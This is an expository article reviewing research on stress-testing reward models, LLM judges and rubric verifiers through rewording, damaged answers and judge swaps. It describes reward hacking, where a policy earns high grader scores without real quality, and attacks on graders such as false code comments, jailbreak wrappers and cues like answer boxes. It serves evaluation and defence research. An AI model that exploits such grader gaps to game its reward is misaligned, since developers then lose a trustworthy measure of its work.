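# Stress-testing reward models and LLM judges by changing the wording, the rubric and the judge

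## What graders do and what a stress test compares

A grader is a model that scores the outputs of other AI systems. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judge Reliability Harness* that human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, and models now do much of the grading. A stress test checks whether a grader's scores are reliable enough for how developers use them. Researchers reword or damage the text being graded, change the written criteria, or replace the grader with a different model, and then compare the verdicts before and after. They worry most about training, because a system that learns by earning high scores can also learn whatever the grader rewards by mistake.

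### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A *reward model* takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually train one on human preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. The usual link between the numbers and the preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then

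P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

where e is about 2.718. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73 that people prefer A, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula. A 2 from one reward model therefore has no fixed meaning beside a 2 from another.

An *LLM judge* is a general large language model, like those behind chatbots, prompted to score one response or choose between two. The prompt often contains a *rubric*, which is a written set of criteria with any weights or scale. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge and the rubric as one measuring instrument, so the same model with two different rubrics counts as two evaluators. In the paper's example, a customer-service rubric requires only that answers be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it may give a high mark to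 a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

A *verifier* decides whether a response is correct or meets a stated criterion, and normally returns yes or no. In mathematics it takes in the response and the known answer. Some verifiers are plain programs full of hand-written matching rules, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, note that such rules can reject "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours". Others are language models. For open-ended questions there is no answer key, so a model-based verifier goes through a rubric and returns a yes or no for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn those answers into a score between 0 and 1:

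rubric score = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

A rubric may also give negative weights to things that a response should avoid, and a response earns the absolute value of each weight by avoiding the thing it applies to. The labels for graders overlap in practice. For example, a language model prompted to check one criterion is both a judge and a verifier. The important things for a stress test are the grader's input, its output and what the score is used for.

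In training, the grader's score serves as the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model being trained, called the *policy*, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Graders also produce many of the figures in published benchmarks. A grading mistake in a benchmark gives a wrong measure of how good a model is, but in training it changes the model itself, because the policy produces thousands of outputs and is rewarded each time one benefits from the mistake.

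### Proxy score and intended quality

Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot about a drug that is risky for people with kidney disease. The rubric has three criteria: "states the dose and warns about kidney disease" (weight 5), "says how often to take it" (weight 3), and "says when to call a doctor" (weight 2). The chatbot gives only the dose and the schedule. This meets only the second criterion, so the score should be 3/10, or 0.3. But the verifier finds the dose, gives full credit for the first criterion, and returns 0.8.

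The 0.8 is the *proxy score*, the score the grader gives. The *intended quality* is what the designers wanted the score to measure, which here includes whether a patient with bad kidneys would be warned. Researchers can't measure intended quality directly, so they estimate it from human labels, known answers or stronger graders. A *reference panel* is a group of stronger judges, kept out of training, that researchers use to check a grader's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and called the panel a stronger reference, not the truth. In a *judge swap*, a related check, researchers score the same outputs with a different judge and keep everything else fixed.

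Some gap between the proxy score and the intended quality is unavoidable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every grader as a lossy compression of what people want. A grader reduces many considerations to one number, so quite different responses can get the same score. For example, a verifier that checks only the final answer may give identical marks to a sound proof and an invented argument. The dose-only reply and the complete reply are another such pair. This becomes a problem when a policy finds the response that is easier to produce. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its proxy score without a matching rise in intended quality.

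### The origin of the worry

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI studied what happens to true quality as a policy is optimised harder against a learned reward. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and measured how the gold score changed.

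The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. For best-of-n the curve fitted a simple form:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the original policy would write, and is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance. α sets the early gain and β the eventual loss, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. This form was chosen using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when tested with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller β, and more preference data also helped.

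The authors acknowledge that a weakness of this setup is its use of a reward model as the gold standard. The experiment can't detect mismatches between the gold model's scores and what people want, and the gold and proxy models may share errors that a human would catch. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the same question with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies, but still used a model in place of people. Their result suggests that the amount of optimisation a proxy can safely undergo grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it, so collecting more preferences raises that limit slowly.

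### Invariance and sensitivity

Discovering a grader's flaws through a full training run is expensive, so stress tests try to find them beforehand by editing what the grader reads. There are two basic kinds of edit. The verdict should stay the same after a *meaning-preserving change* and change after a *meaning-changing edit*. A grader that meets the first requirement has *invariance*, and one that meets the second has *sensitivity*.

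In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed this pair of tests from software engineering to check programs that classify the mood of a text. Swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline should not change the predicted mood, and adding "You are lame." should not make the prediction more positive. The tester needs a firm expectation about what the edit should do, but not a correct label for the original tweet.

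The example in the table shows why to run both tests. One test rewords a complete answer to the drug question, and the other deletes the kidney warning from that answer. The table gives the verdicts of three imaginary verifiers on the criterion about dose and kidney disease.

| Verifier | Complete answer | Reworded | Warning deleted | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the criterion correctly | met | met | not met | pass | pass |
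| Gives every answer the same verdict | met | met | met | pass | fail |
| Reverses its verdict after any edit | met | not met | not met | fail | pass |

The verifier in the middle row never reads the answer, so its invariance is perfect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines invariance as the share of meaning-preserving changes after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity as the share of meaning-changing edits after which it differs. The paper proves that any combination of the two is possible, so a high score on one guarantees nothing about the other. A grader that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Averaging the two measures doesn't help, since both of these useless graders score 0.5.

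The researchers also measured invariance and sensitivity on seven judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and human annotators determined which edits changed the correct answer. Moving the cut-off between verdicts can raise one property while lowering the other, so the researchers compared all seven judges at settings where invariance was at least 0.90. Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561. Across the group, deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only about a fifth of the time. The test covers one fairly subtle kind of judgment and uses small edits, so I would not apply these sensitivity figures to a missing kidney warning.

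Whether an edit preserves meaning depends on the criterion. Making an answer more formal doesn't change the dose it gives, but it matters a lot if the rubric requires a friendly tone. The size of the edit is no guide, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a medical instruction and a complete rewrite can leave it intact. Even a harmless edit may justify a slightly different score from a reward model. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) therefore apply the same change to both responses in a pair and check whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order.

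### Unstable scores, wrong scores and exploitable gaps

Failures on these tests often end up under the single heading of "unreliable graders", although they support quite different conclusions.

An *unstable score* changes when nothing relevant has changed. Some of this may be random, because a language model can return different verdicts on identical input. Dev and colleagues test for this separately by sending the judge exact duplicates, and *JudgeSense* (2026) compares each judge's consistency under rewording with its consistency on identical input. If a judge's verdicts match 92% of the time on identical input and 88% of the time after a rewording, the rewording accounts for only four of the twelve points of disagreement.

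A *wrong score* does not match the quality the grader is meant to measure, even if the grader gives the same score every time. A verifier that credits the dose-only answer ten times out of ten is stable but wrong. Showing that a score is wrong requires outside evidence about the answer, because repeat runs only show whether the score is stable.

An *exploitable gap* is a kind of output with a high proxy score and low intended quality that a policy or developer could produce on purpose or by training. To show that a wrong score reveals such a gap, researchers have to show that the error favours the policy, and many errors do not. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based mathematics verifiers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, but the answers they accepted were right more than 99% of the time. Such errors discard correct answers and slow down learning, but they give a policy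 almost nothing to exploit.

They also need independent evidence that the high-scoring output is bad. Roy and colleagues include this requirement in their Verified Fool Rate. One model writes responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and the judge scores them. A separate verifier then decides whether each high-scoring response is a violation, without seeing the attack strategy or the judge's score. The measure counts only responses that pass the score threshold and that the verifier confirms as violations. A correct answer that gains half a point from a change of wording would not count, because it is still correct.

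Finally, the failure has to be repeatable. One credited dose-only answer might be an accident. If the verifier credits such answers across many drugs and phrasings, a policy can collect the reward without including warnings, and Mahmoud and colleagues did find verifiers crediting half-met criteria of this kind during training. Random error is much harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then partly selects for noise. True quality still rises, but if quality and noise vary equally, it rises only half as much as the score. For true quality to fall, as it did in their experiments, the noise must behave differently or the grader must make systematic errors that optimisation can find.

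An attack that meets all these conditions shows that the gap exists and that someone can exploit it. It doesn't show whether a policy would find the gap during ordinary training, and a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to this. Huang and colleagues found that some verifiers fine-tuned to classify answers more accurately were easier for a policy to hack than the off-the-shelf models they were meant to improve on.

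## Rewording prompts and answers without changing their meaning

RewardBench is a public test set of 2,985 items for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the better response higher. The share of items it gets right is its *ranking accuracy*. By the end of 2024, the best reward models had a ranking accuracy of 95% or more. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was partly overfitting, meaning that the models had learned quirks of the test items or of similar training data that have nothing to do with quality. In March 2025 they published reWordBench, which alters RewardBench items in ways that should leave the better response better, and checked how many items the top models still got right.

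### The 28 changes in reWordBench

Nine of the changes are fixed templates. Some are trivial, such as putting quotation marks around the text or extra spaces around the punctuation. Others are much harsher, such as encoding the prompt in a letter-shift cipher or pasting the better response in front of the prompt with an instruction to ignore that response.

Ten changes imitate the noise found in real use. The language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrases the prompt and both responses. Translation software turns the text into Spanish and back five times. Speech software reads it aloud and transcribes the recording. The rest add typos, delete a word, or replace letters with ones from other alphabets that look the same to people but that computers store as different characters.

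The remaining nine changes apply only to particular subjects. In Python items, one change renames the variables and strips out spaces without changing what the program does. Another adds comments that call every line of the better program bad and every line of the worse program good. The mathematics change swaps the two responses' formats for the final answer. In the safety items, the better response is a refusal, and four changes wrap the harmful request in a jailbreak, which is text written to make a chatbot drop its safety rules.

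Only two of the 28 changes, the Llama rewrite and the translation into Spanish and back, are paraphrases in the ordinary sense. The layout changes, the look-alike letters and the renamed variables keep the content but barely change the wording. The pasted response, the false comments and the jailbreaks are adversarial additions, which preserve the ranking only in the sense that a careful reader would disregard them. A reward model misled by the false comments has a real weakness, but that weakness is a susceptibility to labels and tells us little about how the model handles a reworded answer. An average over all 28 changes therefore mostly measures the effects of changes other than paraphrase.

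Wu and colleagues mainly compare rankings rather than raw scores, because even a harmless edit can justify a slightly different score. For example, quotation marks around an answer look odd but don't change its meaning. However, comparing rankings can miss large changes in scores. If two responses score 4 and 3 before an edit and 2 and 1 after it, their ranking stays the same, but a policy in training would receive a very different reward. The researchers found edits that barely affected ranking accuracy but changed the raw scores a lot, so they call their accuracy results a lower bound on the problem.

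### What happened to the ten reward models

The test covered ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard on 2 December 2024. Seven were ordinary reward models that output a number, with 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. The other three were language models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters that read both responses in one prompt and pick the better one, so they work like LLM judges. The table gives some results for one of the seven reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

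| Change | Kind of edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | layout | 91% | 92% |
| Paraphrase by Llama | paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Into Spanish and back | paraphrase | 90% | 75% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | noise | 91% | 87% |
| One word deleted | noise | 91% | 89% |
| Look-alike letters | noise | 90% | 59% |
| Variables renamed in code | layout | 93% | 91% |
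| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | format | 95% | 73% |
| Better response pasted before the prompt | adversarial addition | 91% | 82% |
| False comments in code | adversarial addition | 93% | 22% |

Plain paraphrasing lowered this model's score more than typos did. It also lowered the others' scores. InternLM2-20B-Reward fell from 88% to 80%, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three judge-like models, fell from 92% to 82%.

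Answer formatting explains the mathematics result. In every RewardBench mathematics item, the better response put its final answer in a box and the worse response put it under a heading, so a model could score well by preferring boxes. Swapping the two formats lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 95% to 73%, and that of its 27-billion-parameter relative, built on Gemma, from 91% to 71%. Neither model had relied on the box alone, or its accuracy would have fallen far below 50%. InternLM2-20B-Reward went from 94% to 95%, so reward models don't all pick up this shortcut.

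The harsher changes pushed many results below the 50% expected from random guessing. The false comments did this to eight of the ten models, and GRM-Llama3.2-3B fell from 96% to 10%. Under one of the jailbreaks, Self-taught-evaluator-Llama3.1-70B fell from 91% to 8%. GRM-Llama3-8B fell from 92% to 19% under a version of the cipher that shifts letters by two places, but I would discount that figure somewhat because the template printed in the paper wrongly describes the shift as thirteen places.

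The ranking of the models also changed, and the most accurate of the seven ordinary reward models on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks the top reward model on the leaderboard may therefore not get the best one for text that differs slightly from the benchmark. The drops were similar for small and large models, and for scoring and judge-like models.

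### Accuracy drops and changed verdicts

These figures are net changes, so they can understate how many verdicts a rewording flips. Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. After a rewording, 10 of those 80 become wrong and 5 of the other 20 become right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, to 75%, but 15 verdicts have flipped.

Let a be the accuracy before the change, p the share of right verdicts that become wrong, and q the share of wrong verdicts that become right. Then

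net drop = a × p − (1 − a) × q

flip rate = a × p + (1 − a) × q

In the example, a is 0.8, p is 0.125 and q is 0.25. The two rates p and q are more informative than either total, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports them separately for language models answering reworded questions. Wu and colleagues define robustness as an unchanged ranking, which means no flips, but they mainly report the drop in accuracy.

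An accuracy table limits what the flip rate can be. When Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 91% to 75% accuracy under paraphrase, at least 16 of every 100 verdicts must have flipped. At most 34 could have flipped, which would happen if all 9 wrong verdicts became right and 25 of the 91 right ones became wrong. That range is wide, and where the actual flip rate falls within it matters for a test of invariance.

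Some changes raised accuracy. QRM-Llama3.1-8B ranked 70% of the Python pairs correctly, and 91% after the researchers added the same negative comment to every line of both programs. At least a fifth of its verdicts changed because of a comment that gave no information about which program was better. When drops in accuracy are averaged, this gain cancels out losses elsewhere.

Changing how items are presented can change many of the judges' labels but barely change how many are correct. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) varied the presentation, and on one standard test of whether a sentence follows from another, the judges changed 1,524 labels. Of these, 701 went from right to wrong. The other 823 had been wrong, and 84.9% of them, or about 699, became right, for a net loss of about two correct labels.

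Paraphrasing can also change many of a judge's answers while barely changing its accuracy. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave judges the logs of an AI agent playing a text game. Each log had 30 steps and one planted error, and the judge had to name the faulty step. The researchers then had DeepSeek V4 Pro reword the agent's reasoning at that step. GPT-4.1's accuracy on 285 logs rose by 1.4 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. But its answer changed on 44 logs, or about one in seven. Twelve answers went from right to wrong, 16 from wrong to right, and 16 from one wrong step to another. Some of these changes may be random, since the researchers did not rerun the judge on the unchanged logs.

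### Training a reward model to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues also tried a repair. They took a dataset in which each response has a quality score from people, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response, and trained a reward model to minimise

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α × (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

averaged over the data. Here x is the prompt, y the response, ỹ its paraphrase, s the human score and RM the reward model's score. The first part penalises a wrong score for the original response. The second part penalises any difference between the response and its paraphrase, and α, which they set to 10, controls how much that difference counts.

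Suppose people scored a response 4, and the model scores it 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5. The first part is 0.25 and the second is 10, so training mostly pushes the model to close the gap between its two scores. If the model gives both texts a 2, the second part is zero, although both scores are badly wrong. Like the verifier that gives every answer the same verdict, a model can be consistent because it ignores what the texts say, and only the first part of the formula prevents this.

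The researchers compared this *regularised* model with a standard one and with a third model that treated each paraphrase as an extra training example with the same human score. They trained all three on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations. The table gives their results on the four parts of RewardBench: ordinary chat, harder chat with subtle differences, safety, and reasoning (code and arithmetic). All figures are percentages or percentage points.

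| Part | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Total drop | Paraphrase drop | Drop from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat | Regularised | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat | Extra examples | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard | Regularised | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
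| Chat Hard | Extra examples | 67.5 | 54.6 | 12.9 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Safety | Regularised | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Safety | Extra examples | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning | Regularised | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 16.6 |
| Reasoning | Extra examples | 85.2 | 67.0 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 19.3 |

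The paper's headline result is on Chat Hard, where the total drop in accuracy shrinks by about half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items, which falls by 4.2 points, while accuracy after the changes rises by 3.6. On Safety, the entire improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items, and the regularised model is worse than the standard one both before and after the changes.

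The paraphrase results are stranger, because paraphrases were the only changes the model trained on. The drop from paraphrasing shrinks a lot on Chat and Safety, but barely changes on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and rises slightly on Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The Reasoning figure is hard to interpret because the paper's appendix excludes mathematics and code from the paraphrase test, and they make up almost all of that part of RewardBench. Most of the benefit on Chat Hard and Reasoning came from the other 27 changes. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that training on paraphrases generalises, and it may well be, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to recognise a reworded answer in difficult cases.

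They also argue that accuracy after the changes is the better guide to quality, since a model that had memorised RewardBench could get every original item right. That is a fair worry about leaderboard models, but less so here, because all three models trained on HelpSteer2 and the 4-point loss on the original items looks like a real drop in quality.

Using the reward model to select responses gives better evidence for the repair. The researchers used the regularised and standard models to select the best of 64 responses to each prompt (best-of-n), then had Llama-3-70B-Instruct compare the two selections. The regularised model's selections won up to 59% of the comparisons. They still won 57% and 58% when the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, so a simple preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the result. However, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training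 paraphrases, so it may favour responses in its own style.

Training on the right kind of task may also help. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that use images and text to score a recorded attempt at a task. The researchers reworded the task by replacing words, restructuring sentences, and switching between describing the action and describing the goal. Two models trained to give rewards, RR-4B and RR-8B, were much steadier than general vision-language models, and greater size alone did not make the general models reliable. Some models were accurate on average but changed their verdicts when the wording changed, while others were consistently wrong regardless of the wording.

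### Rewording what an LLM judge reads

The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues at RAND released in March 2026, applies this kind of test to LLM judges. The open-source program takes graded answers, a judge and its rubric, and builds a test suite for that judge. In their experiments, GPT-4o mini altered the answers by paraphrasing them, changing their spacing and indentation, making them longer or shorter, and rewriting some so that the correct verdict was reversed. Gemini 3 Pro then checked that each altered answer deserved its intended label.

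People can compare each edited text with the original on screen, then accept, correct or reject it. The answers from three of the four benchmarks needed no corrections. The fourth, AgentHarm, contains long transcripts of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 AgentHarm transcripts in which a model had tried to insert a rubric violation, mainly because that model's safety training interfered with its edits. Automatic test generation seems to work well for short answers but much less well for long transcripts.

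The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They scored student essays from 1 to 6 on Persuade and mostly answered yes or no about harmful content on HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label.

| Change to the answer | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicates) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
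| Spacing and indentation (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter | 47.5% | not run | 72.5% |
| Correct verdict reversed | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of format disturb judges more than changes of wording. The format scores are lower than the paraphrase scores on Persuade and HarmBench, but higher on FORTRESS. A bigger problem is that the harness compares each verdict with the expected label, not with the judge's own verdict on the original answer. A judge that disagreed with the label from the start therefore fails the paraphrase test even if its verdict never changes. On Persuade, the judges matched the label on 60% of paraphrased essays but only 37.5% of exact duplicates. Rewording an essay can hardly make a judge more consistent than leaving it unchanged,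 so these figures must reflect something other than stability.

The FORTRESS results are the most plausible sign of sensitivity to wording, with 83.3% on duplicates and 57.5% on paraphrases. But each test used about ten answers, so one answer moves a judge's score by about 10 points. A judge that scores 6 out of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, and I'd be more willing to use the harness than to quote its first results.

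On AgentHarm, where the edits were meant to change the verdict, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each gave the expected verdict on 87.5% of the transcripts with an inserted violation. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark, did so on 68.75%. Gemini was less accurate on transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, with 75% correct.

### Separating rewording from random variation

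A judge can change its verdict when it sees the same input again, and how often this happens varies a lot between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini judged pairs of answers, and its flip rate on identical input was 0% for two knowledge questions and 46% for a coding question. If a rewording flipped 40% of verdicts on that coding question, it would not be evidence that the judge is sensitive to wording, because its verdicts flip at least that often with no rewording.

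*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) corrects for this in much the same way as *JudgeSense*. It subtracts the share of verdicts that change on a plain repeat from the share that change after an edit, and calls the result the *excess*. The paper tests five LLM judges from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash), two older LLM judges, and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by raw flips, but in only three when measured by the excess. The decision models almost never change a verdict on a repeat, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of prompts.

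One of these tests rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with an instruction to keep the content and the conclusion. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were affected to a similar degree. They were no steadier than the 2024 judges on this test, although they had almost stopped favouring whichever answer came first.

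For most of the edits in the study, a decision model's confidence helped predict whether its verdict would flip. Apart from the emotional rewrites and fake citations on the better answer, edits flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. The emotional rewrites flipped confident verdicts too. The probabilities also confirm that an edit can affect a model without changing its ranking. In four of the tests, including the one on tone, the typical decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. If a developer used that probability as a reward, these changes would affect the policy's training.

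### Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning

The judges may not have been wrong about the emotional answers. Both answers to each question were correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite may well be less clear. Lukassen and colleagues raise this problem too. They found that some rewrites reversed almost every LLM judge's choice while others reversed almost none, which could mean that certain questions are hard or that certain rewrites changed more than the tone. The study did not have people read the same rewrites, which is the only way to settle the question.

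The easiest safeguard is to tell the rewriting model to preserve the meaning. Wu and colleagues did this for their paraphrases and then made "small-scale manual checks". For the translated, transcribed and word-deleted texts, they added an automatic filter. The Universal Sentence Encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the filter compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They rejected texts that scored below 0.7 and generated them again. This catches rewrites that change the subject, but a sentence that has lost the word "not" will often pass because its subject is the same. One of the paper's examples of transcription turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which is no longer a list of two animals.

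A second language model can compare the two versions, as Gemini 3 Pro did for the Judge Reliability Harness. This second model should not be one of the models being tested. GPT-4.1 rated 569 of Xu and Gao's 570 rewrites as equivalent, but they gave this result little weight because GPT-4.1 was also one of their judges. The rewrite it rejected had changed a note that an agent kept "repeating" a command three times into an instruction to "say" the command three times.

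Xu and Gao relied more on human readers, who compared 60 of the rewrites with their originals and found 56 equivalent, 4 with minor differences and none with a material difference. This is good evidence that the rewrites kept their meaning, but a sample of 60 could show no failures even if the true failure rate were around 5%. In a test with 285 logs, that rate would produce about 14 bad rewrites, which could account for about a third of the 44 answers that GPT-4.1 changed.

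Two other features of their design are worth copying. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro only the passage it was rewriting, without the correct answer, so it could not deliberately make the error easier or harder to find. They also ran a control in which DeepSeek reworded the step before the error. GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 37 logs in the control, close to the 44 in the main test, so it was not especially sensitive to the wording of the faulty step.

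A paraphrase can also change too little to be a useful test. Xu and Gao checked for this with a simple word-counting classifier that had learned to identify the faulty step from its vocabulary alone. After the paraphrase, it still found the step in 273 of 285 logs, but with a much smaller margin, so the paraphrase had weakened the vocabulary clue without removing it. The judges' steady accuracy is therefore evidence against heavy reliance on exact phrases, but weaker evidence against reliance on vocabulary in general.

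A judge can pass even a careful paraphrase test without doing its job. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to find the planted errors. Both scored almost 100%, and rewording the faulty step did not lower their scores. But the method of planting errors had left the agent's reasoning blank after the faulty step in nearly every log. When the researchers filled in those blanks with plausible reasoning and left the faulty step unchanged, the smaller model fell from 99.7% to 0.6% and the larger from 99.7% to 68.8% in one pair of training runs. The models had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped, which rewording the faulty step did not change.

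## Damaged or empty answers that still score well

Rewording tests only whether a grader's score stays the same when the meaning does. To test whether the score falls when an answer gets worse, researchers plant an error, reverse a statement, delete a passage, attach the answer to a different question, or replace it with text with no content.

Researchers need to check that an edit does the intended damage. Deleting a random sentence may remove only filler, and a clumsy edit may lose points for bad prose even though the grader missed the error. The better studies therefore change only one thing in the answer and have people confirm that the result is worse.

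### One planted error in a medical answer

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, give the example of a medical answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose and gets nearly the same score as the safe version. To find out how common this is, they used HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, three medical benchmarks in which an LLM judge checks answers against a rubric. OpenAI's o3 model answered the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did not see the rubric, then planted a single error in each answer. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, invented studies and treatments that are dangerous for the particular patient.

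Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, read 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of these reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or care. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. Their disagreements were mostly about errors such as overconfidence and unnecessary trips to hospital, and there was strong agreement that wrong doses matter.

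The researchers measured sensitivity with a paired AUROC:

AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of pairs that tie

A grader that always prefers the original gets 1, and one that can't tell the two answers apart gets 0.5. The score on HealthBench was 0.599, which means the share of pairs the original won was about 20 percentage points higher than the share it lost (2 × 0.599 − 1). Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. The score on HealthBench Professional was only slightly better than chance, perhaps because its rubrics have about two criteria per question, while HealthBench's have about eleven.

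The problem seems to come mostly from the rubrics. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs, ties were still the most common result for both. In a separate test with detailed rubrics on pairs of correct and false medical answers, removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered the AUROC on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. If no criterion mentions the dose, for example, a judge can follow the rubric correctly and still give full marks to an answer that recommends an overdose.

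When an answer with an error ties with one without it, the error goes unpunished, but a policy earns no extra reward for making it. Training encourages the error when an invented detail satisfies a criterion that an honest answer would miss. For example, a rubric that gives points for citing evidence will reward a made-up study if the judge doesn't check that the study exists.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added each type of error to the rubric as a criterion. On part of HealthBench, this caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors, but the judge also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second checked each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs that had tied, this flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but some of those flags may have been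 right, since nobody had verified the answers.

### Reversing, deleting and padding

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, used cruder damage and varied the amount. They took answers from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, and turned statements into their opposites, deleted parts at random, or added irrelevant text. They argue that a trustworthy grader should lower its score in all three cases. The case for a lower score is clearest when statements are reversed, because a deleted sentence may have contributed nothing.

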